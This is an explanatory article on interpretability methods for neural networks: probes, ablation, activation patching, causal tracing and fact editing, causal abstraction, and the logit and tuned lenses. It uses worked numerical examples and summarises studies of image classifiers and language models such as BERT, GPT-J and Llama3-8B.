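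*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that sufficiently deep image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers make the classes linearly separable, so a linear probe there is already nearly as accurate as the whole network. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation and add little accuracy. This is compatible with an equal contribution from every layer, as measured by D, because D and a probe's accuracy measure different things. Once a plane separates two clusters, making each cluster half as wide lowers D but cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

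However, the compression hurts performance on other datasets. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on images from datasets that the network had not been trained for, and these probes did worse inside the tunnel than before it. Details that were useless for the original classes would have helped with the new ones. The result shows that these details became harder for a linear classifier to use, but not that they were gone.

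Du, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, report a similar drawback when they tried to identify which picture a person was looking at from electrical or magnetic recordings of brain activity. They matched the recordings to a vision model's activations, and using an intermediate layer instead of the final one improved performance by 22% to 58%, depending on the model. They suggest neural collapse as the reason. This is speculative, because several of their models, such as DINOv2, learned without class labels and so would not be expected to collapse onto class averages. Du and colleagues also compared the layers on the test data, which they acknowledge makes that comparison exploratory.

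### What each layer loses by itself

All of these measurements describe the combined effect of every layer up to some depth. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a study from October 2026, isolated the contribution of single layers. Since a convolutional filter reads only one small patch at a time, they took one patch of each layer's input from each of 40,000 images, recorded the layer's output at that place, and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from this output. On other images they then calculated

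R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches)

so 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder did no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of nine standard image classifiers, R² fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last layer to 0.79 in the last.

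Depth turned out to be a less consistent guide than the room each layer has. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many directions in activation space account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divided this by the number of values the layer puts out at each place. Four layers of ResNet-50 have exactly the same shape, with 1,152 numbers in and 128 out, but differ in this ratio:

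| Layer | Input directions per output value | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Training usually made little difference to how much information a layer preserved. A decoder could usually recover about as much when the layer's weights were replaced with random ones. In 10 of 13 networks, the trained weights preserved slightly less on average, and the average difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.10 to +0.04. Much of the fall in R² with depth therefore comes from the shape of the layer and the patches that reach it, so the fall doesn't show that each layer has learned to discard irrelevant details.

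A high R² late in the network doesn't mean the photograph is still intact either. In the last layer of ResNet-18, R² was 0.93 after training on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, but 0.49 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Layers with random weights showed the same difference, which suggests that the inputs caused it. Earlier layers had probably already reduced the ten-class images to a few directions, so the last layer had little left to discard.

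What a decoder can recover from a layer is also only a lower limit on the information that survives there. More powerful decoders recovered more from layers with a tight bottleneck. Neighbouring filters read overlapping patches, so information missing from the output at one position may be present in the output next to it. A layer that reads and writes 128 channels at every position produces as many numbers as it receives, even though each patch has nine times as many numbers as the output at its centre.

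### Language models

Much of this picture depends on features of image classification that language modeling lacks. An image classifier has a few fixed classes, and training can drive its errors on them to zero. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so they can't all lie at the equal angles that neural collapse requires. The same text can also continue in many ways, so no model can predict every next token correctly. It is also much harder to tell what the task doesn't need, because a name that is irrelevant to the next word may determine a word 500 tokens later, and attention can retrieve the name from its earlier position.

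Intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, is one way to compare the two kinds of network. A coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but a single number is enough to locate a point along it. A common estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d.

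Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* that the intrinsic dimension of an image classifier's representations first rises with depth and then falls steadily towards the output. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on new images. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that five language models had a phase of high dimension in their intermediate layers. The layers in this phase were the first whose representations worked well for other language tasks. Language models therefore also expand their representations before reducing them, but this doesn't show that they discard the same kind of information as image classifiers.

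Entropy across depth is easier to misread as evidence of a bottleneck. Here it measures how evenly a set of activation vectors spreads over different directions, and in many language models it drops sharply in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the drop to a few enormous activations, typically at the first token of the text. One huge vector dominates the total, so the measured entropy falls even if the vectors at all the other positions stay varied.

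Neither measure can show that a language model has lost part of its input, and there is a strong argument that it usually hasn't. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost all weights, two different texts never produce exactly the same vector at the last position. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the hidden activations. So, strictly speaking, the mutual information between the text and any layer stays at its maximum, as it does in the small tanh networks. Depth instead changes how easily a probe or the next layer can extract each part of that information.

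## How can one tell whether a network uses what a layer contains?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a rich catalogue of the information present in network activations. To find out which of that information a network uses, one has to change an activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

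### Removing a part

The simplest such change is ablation, which replaces an activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several possible values, including zero, the average over many inputs, and the activation's value on another input (resample ablation). The choice of value can change the conclusion. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the output is h₁ − 2h₂, and the neuron h₂ is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the other three.

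| Input | Intact output | h₂ set to 0 | h₂ set to its mean, ¼ | h₂ copied from input (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −½ | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

Setting h₂ to zero damages only one answer, so a researcher who tested only the other three inputs would conclude that the network doesn't need this neuron. Replacing h₂ with its mean, ¼, changes every answer, but h₂ never takes that value in normal use. A value copied from another input is always one that h₂ does take, but the result depends on which input it came from, so researchers average over many.

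Zero ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. A neuron whose activation is 5 for every input carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on that constant, so setting it to zero could ruin the output. Mean ablation would leave it at 5. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation inherently produces activations outside the normal range.

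### Removing one property

Ablating a neuron or a layer removes everything it contributes, which is too crude for testing whether a network uses, say, the tense of a verb. If a direction w of length 1 separates past from present, one can remove only the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). A property usually has more than one such direction, so in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the step. They trained a linear probe, removed its directions, and trained a new probe on what was left, until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the network on the altered activations.

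They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. In their first experiment, they removed properties from BERT's last layer while the word to be predicted was still visible in the input, so the intact model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
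| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, so the last step of the model clearly depends on that information. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys nearly everything.

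Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removing them. Six is a small sample, and the number of directions removed differs greatly between properties, so Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties by importance. Still, a probe can read the phrase boundaries even though the network doesn't need them at that point, as with tense in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained.

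They also removed properties from earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage to BERT's ability to fill in a hidden word around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only in the last layers. Choosing the layer with the best probe score would have missed layer 3.

Removal also has a weakness, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. When researchers removed the part of speech from one of the first seven layers but left the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, because those layers had rebuilt most of the information. A small effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that the network didn't use the property.

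### Copying an activation between runs

In most situations, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends replacing ablation with patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Take the sentence about John and Mary again, with invented numbers:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4. The researcher saves every activation.
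2. In the altered run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John". The difference is −2.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The difference is now 1.

The recovery score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

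A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The two sentences differ by one word, so the patch can carry over only information that depends on who gave the drink. Ablation would also have removed everything else in the activation.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an activation from the altered run into the clean one. This tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour, whereas patching from the clean run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose two attention heads each detect the repeated name, and either alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Restoring one head then brings back the whole behaviour, while disrupting one has no effect. If the network needs both heads, restoring one has no effect and disrupting one destroys the behaviour. A researcher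 who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss the heads.

#### Reading a map of recovery scores

Researchers often patch the residual stream at every layer and token position and draw the scores as a grid. The transformer's design determines the scores at the corners of this grid. Patching the altered word at its embedding always gives 1, because it turns the altered sentence back into the original. Patching the last position after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector. Patching the last position's embedding gives 0, because the word there is the same in both runs. Patching the altered word's position after the last layer also gives 0, because that vector can no longer affect those logits.

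What one learns from the map is how the scores change between the corners. As long as patching the altered word restores the answer, the information is still at that position, or later layers will fetch it from there. Once patching the last position restores the answer, that position has already received the information. A high score at some other position in between suggests that the information passes through it. Curth and colleagues made such maps for their stories about family relationships by changing one relationship in each story. Models generally began combining information across positions at earlier layers when the chain of relationships was longer. (The same technique can test whether middle layers represent a concept separately from its language.)

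### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". Then they restored one vector at a time to its clean value and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

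Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring single vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers necessarily recovered much of it. An unexpected second peak appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs at most 1.6.

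To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a vector in an early layer while keeping the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. The restored vector then had almost no effect, so its influence must pass through the MLPs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and put out facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They tested this by editing. Their method, ROME, changes the second table of weights, W, in a single MLP. If k is the input to that table when the model reads "Space Needle", and v is an output that makes the model say "Paris", the new table is

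W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which inputs the table usually receives, and including it changes the outputs for those inputs as little as possible. On a standard test, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This confirmation is weaker than it looks. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it points to. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact in GPT-J, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed outside layers 4 to 9, where the usual methods edit, but edits there still worked. ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

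At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME succeeded nearly everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods and other measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Tracing predicted success there, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

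A successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Each layer adds to a stream that all later layers take as input, so a strong enough addition at any of many depths can override the output the model would otherwise give. The tracing results still show that the vectors at the subject's last token carry information that GPT-2 XL uses for its answer, but they are much weaker evidence about which weights hold a given fact.

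### How interventions mislead

A network may react to an intervention in ways that hide a component's normal contribution. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference. When a researcher removes the head, later components might add 2 more than usual, so the difference falls by only 1. Researchers call this self-repair. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda showing that later components partly compensate for removed attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input.

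Experiments on brains can err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much a behavior depends on a region. Hu and colleagues recount that briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches stops their singing at once, but permanently destroying the region causes only a deficit from which the birds recover. The immediate effect is misleading because the sudden change disrupts circuits further along. Removing several parts together can reveal compensation. In mice planning a movement, activity recovered after researchers silenced one side of a motor area, because the other side could restore it. When they silenced both sides, activity didn't recover before the planning period ended.

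An intervention can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Suppose the activations of two neurons are always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Patching only one of them gives (1, −1). Training never required sensible behaviour in that state, so the output may tell us little about how the network normally works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a clean value may be incompatible with the altered context, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) raises the same concern about the random noise used in causal tracing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, where the change lies along directions that don't affect the output, from cases where the unusual state itself causes the behaviour.

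Results also depend on the metric. In the example with John and Mary, the patch moved the logit difference from −2 to 1, halfway to the clean run's 4, which gives a recovery of 0.5. Counting only these two names, the probability of "Mary" rose from 12% to 73%, compared with 98% in the clean run, which gives a recovery of 0.71. Recovery is complete if the metric is only which of the two names is more likely.

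| Measure | Altered | Patched | Clean | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 12% | 73% | 98% | 0.71 |
| "Mary" ranked first | no | yes | yes | 1.00 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate a change near the point where the prediction flips, which is another reason to use logit differences. The layers a map highlights may also depend on which word is changed, because changing the second "John" traces information about who gave the drink, while changing one of the first two names traces information about who was there.

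### Testing an entire algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether the network follows a particular algorithm, whereas the methods above test whether a part matters. The researcher writes down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables, and proposes where in the network each variable is represented. The researcher then tests this proposal with an interchange intervention, which swaps a variable's value between two inputs in both the algorithm and the network.

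One algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 replaces the value in 27 + 64, the algorithm returns 81 instead of 91. A network that implements the algorithm should also return 81 when researchers copy the matching part of its activations from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that researchers usually summarise the whole evaluation with this number.

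The variable may be spread across several neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They compute φ(h) for both inputs, swap the chosen coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ before the network continues. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts, and usually restricts φ to rotations.

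#### The objection

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a restriction on the map φ, almost any network fits almost any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem assumes that different inputs always give different activations, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input from its activations, itself compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and move the network to a state that produces this answer.

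They also trained such maps on language models from the open Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names occur. With a nonlinear φ, interchange accuracy was essentially perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear φ came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This is the same problem as with probes, where a powerful probe could learn the task itself.

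Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives complete control over the network's behaviour. But a good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs nobody has tried. A child who uses a general rule to tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation should still be able to do so when arrows replace some of the pictures. A map built separately for each known input gives no reason to expect the network to generalize in this way.

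An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the reply. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't occurred in training. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has only memorised its examples, provided the new inputs differ from those examples in a relevant way.

#### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this isn't a complete solution. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it when choosing a verb. The verb is singular if the second number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so both correctly get a singular verb.

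If we now swap only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the vector for "the man" becomes (0, 2) and the verb turns plural. The patch has turned a difference in the unused number into a change in the one the model uses, so the model appears to make verbs plural for women when it doesn't. The researchers produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

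Using the same kind of map, researchers found a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations alone had failed. Swaps along it changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, down from 99.1%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The model seems not to need this variable for addition, although self-repair could explain part of the result.

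Researchers had already disagreed about such cases. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a patch can create an illusion by combining a direction the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't wrong just because it involves an ignored direction. The carry experiment suggests testing a patch by removing whatever it controls and seeing whether the original ability suffers.

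### Present, used, role known

Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the causal ladder, which ranks observing a correlation below changing something and measuring the effect. In their example, if changing a layer alters how often a model refuses requests, this supports the claim that changing the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around the refusals. Hu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish showing that a component matters from knowing which operation it performs.

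| Claim | Evidence needed | What may still be unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | A probe reads it better than suitable controls | Whether later layers use it |
| The network uses it | Removing or replacing it changes the output as expected, and more than a comparable random change does | What the network does with it |
| Its role is known | A stated operation correctly predicts the results of new interventions | Whether the same holds for other inputs and networks |

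In BERT's last layer, phrase boundaries reach only the first row, while the 12 parts of speech reach the second. The middle MLPs in GPT-2 XL also reach the second row, and Meng and colleagues have proposed a role for them. The carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B is a reason to be cautious about the second row, because replacing it had the expected effect but removing it had almost none.

To get to the last row, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance what operation a component performs, where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should stay the same. For instance, if a head detects repeated names, disrupting it should change what later heads receive when a name occurs twice but make little difference when no name repeats. Predictions like this require some account of how the components connect, which researchers try to provide by tracing circuits.

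## At what depth does a language model's answer appear?

A language model computes logits only from its last vector. But the residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's final step to an earlier layer and see which token would come out. This method, which dates from 2020, is the logit lens:

lens logits at layer l = U · Norm(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, Norm is the final rescaling, and U is the unembedding. Applying the lens at every layer gives a series of predictions, one per layer.

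Apart from the rescaling, the lens scores a choice between two words by adding up the contributions to their logit difference so far and counting those of the remaining layers as zero.

On GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens failed on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

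The lens can mislead at an intermediate layer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the unembedding directions are (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". At layer 10 the stream is (1, 3), so the lens scores "John" 2 higher than "Mary". But the later layers add about (4, 0) for every prompt, so the final vector is (5, 3) and the model outputs "Mary".

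The lens also relies on all layers sharing one coordinate system. If the middle layers store evidence for "Mary" in the second number and a later layer moves it to the first, the model loses no information, but at the middle layers the lens counts that evidence in favour of "John". Belrose and colleagues found that how the stream varies between inputs changes gradually from layer to layer, and often sharply at the last one.

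The KL divergence between the lens's average output and the model's average output measures the resulting bias. It is calculated as Σ p·log₂(p/q) and is zero when the distributions p and q are the same. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion weights, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

### A correction for each layer

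The tuned lens adds a trained correction before the final step:

tuned lens logits at layer l = U · Norm(A(l)h(l) + b(l))

The table A(l) can change the coordinates, and the list b(l) can stand in for what the later layers add on average. In the example above, b = (4, 0) would be enough. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, so training doesn't push the lens to learn more about language than the model's output contains.

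The correction greatly reduced the bias. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each from the model's own activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

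However, the correction includes information about later layers. In the example, the stream at layer 10 favours "John", and the tuned lens outputs "Mary" only because it was trained on what later layers usually do. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close the stream already was to an answer rather than predict how it would change.

In the extreme case, a layer holds no information about the next token. The tuned lens then minimizes its training loss by always outputting the average of the model's final distributions, so its top token will be a common one such as "the". That would look like a sensible first guess by the model, although it came from the lens.

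### One prompt, layer by layer

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed predictions through four open models, mainly with the tuned lens. One of their examples asks Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, to label the sentiment of a text as "positive" or "negative". These tokens ranked first:

| Layer (counting from 0) | Top token |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | "neighborhood" |
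| 7 to 14 | a line break |
| 15 | "289" |
| 19 to 29 | "positive" |

At layer 18, "neutral" ranked second, although it wasn't one of the permitted answers. By layer 29, "negative" ranked second. On a multiple-choice question, the same model's top token was "The" at layer 2, "110" at layer 12 and "B" at layer 21.

The model may not have judged the text to be positive by layer 19. The published list gives ranks without probabilities, so the lead of "positive" could be tiny. Gupta and colleagues also found that, averaged over many sentiment prompts, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer, and the other models had similar biases. An early "positive" may therefore be a default that has little to do with the text.

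### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens came from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. When the first layer's top token was rare, later layers changed it nearly every time.

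Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model relies on how common each token is. They ran two tests to check whether the lens was producing the pattern. In the first, the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer did. In the second, they trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less towards the loss, and "the" still ranked first very often in the early layers.

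The second test makes it less likely that the lens favours common tokens merely because they appeared more often in its training. The first test provides little evidence, because a lens that filled in averages wherever a layer held little information would pass it too. The logit lens instead produced mostly rare tokens in the early layers, probably because it decodes those layers badly. So the data show that early layers contain too little information to predict most tokens. It is less clear whether the model itself forms a prediction in those layers, since it doesn't need one before the last layer.

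The study also recorded the first layer at which the token that the model eventually chose reached first place. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the numbers are averages:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

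Later tokens of an answer, such as "City" after "New York", are easier to predict, and they became the model's top prediction at earlier layers. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, this happened around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third.

The early guesses partly explain the result for determiners. If the lens ranks "the" first on most prompts, it will be right in the early layers whenever the answer is "the". The comparison between facts doesn't have this problem, but it covers only prompts that the models answered correctly. When the models recalled a wrong fact, longer answers didn't need more layers than one-token answers.

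For questions with a fixed set of answers, the permitted options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network. Their order then changed in the second half, and on multiple-choice questions the top-ranked letter kept switching.

### How many stages?

Other researchers divide the same depth differently, because they measure other things. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They began by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, while changes in the middle did little damage. This suggested that layers at different depths do different kinds of work, and they propose four stages:

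1. **Detokenization.** Early layers join tokens into words and names. Their attention goes mostly to the nearest tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first pieces of a word such as "circumnavigate" to its last piece.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out what the words mean in context. Linear probes that tested whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences did best in the middle of the network, where the logit lens's predictions were still very uncertain.
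3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, there are MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. These "prediction neurons" are most common at about 85% of depth. A probe that read a group of them could tell whether the next word would end in "-ing" better than a probe that read any single one.
4. **Residual sharpening.** Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons. When the researchers ran a block of five layers from the second half twice, the final predictions became more certain.

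Lad and colleagues identified both kinds of neuron by multiplying their output weights by the unembedding, which relies on the same assumption as the logit lens. This method would miss a neuron in an early layer that favours a word by triggering a later neuron, which may partly explain why prediction neurons seem to start halfway through the model. They also say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

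Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who traced the drop in entropy in the middle layers to enormous activations at the first token, use the same activations to define three phases:

- **Mixing**, up to about 20% of depth. Attention spreads widely over the text. In some models this phase lasts for only one layer.
- **Compression**, from 20% to 85%. The vector at the first token becomes a thousand or more times as long as the others. Many heads put nearly all their attention on it and, because it gives them almost nothing to copy, add little to the stream.
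- **Refinement**, from 85% to the end. The vectors at the other tokens grow until the lengths are similar again, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it.

An experiment on Llama3-8B showed that the huge activation causes the middle phase. With the first MLP's output removed at the first token, the activation didn't develop, no head concentrated its attention on that token, and the entropy of the vectors stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

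Experiments by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues with lenses and probes show how much the apparent depth of an answer depends on the method. With the logit lens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. Linear probes trained on the same questions did best between 25% and 75% of depth and got worse after that. Information that helps with the answer is therefore available well before the answer becomes a likely next token. The researchers suggest that compression makes the middle layers good for probes, but their evidence is mainly that compression and the best probe results occur at the same depth.

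The accounts give the same order of events, and both Lad's and Queipo-de-Llano's groups found a change at around 85% depth. Both groups also saw predictions begin to form around the midpoint. Lad and colleagues start a new stage there, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't, since the huge activations don't change at that point. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, also suggests three regions. The number of stages seems to depend more on the measurement than on the models.

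### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Later layers don't always improve an answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts with up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. In some prompts, the labels were swapped in a fixed way so that every example was wrong, with all sports labelled "animals", for instance.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy with right and wrong examples was similar at first and separated at layers 13 to 14 on nearly every dataset. From there it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues then switched off everything after layer 16, or only the attention heads or the MLPs in those layers. Averaged over 14 datasets, the accuracy was:

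| GPT-J | Wrong examples | Right examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late layers off | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only late attention heads off | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only late MLPs off | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Nearly all the harm came from the attention heads. Some of these attend to and copy the labels of earlier examples that resemble the new case. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between right and wrong examples, and had hardly any effect when the examples were right.

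Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking". All 11 models they tested did better on such prompts with fewer layers, but the gain varied. For GPT-NeoX, it was less than one percentage point, within the margin of error. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in three models that the logit lens can't decode. On one dataset, accuracy peaked at 40–45% of depth and fell to the level of guessing by the end.

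If every example in a prompt swaps the labels in the same way, a reader could reasonably take the swap to be the task, in which case the later layers are following the prompt and their answers aren't wrong. This can't explain all the results, because stopping early also helped when the example labels were random. The false examples also affected the middle layers. At layer 16, GPT-J was already 16 points worse with false examples than with correct ones.

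A model can also lose a correct answer in its later layers without any misleading examples. In the study of family relationships by Curth and colleagues, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on the longest chains at intermediate layers, but only 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect that the model expected a different prompt format. If so, the middle layers had worked out the relationship, and the last layers were predicting how the text would continue, which is what language models are trained to do.

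#### What the last layers do

According to Lad and colleagues, the last layers remove unlikely candidates, which makes the prediction more certain. In almost all the models Curth and colleagues studied, however, the probability of family words dipped in the final layers and the distribution spread out again. They suggest that this may improve calibration, or how well the probabilities match how often the model is right, and cite earlier work on factual recall in which the last layer reduced overconfidence.

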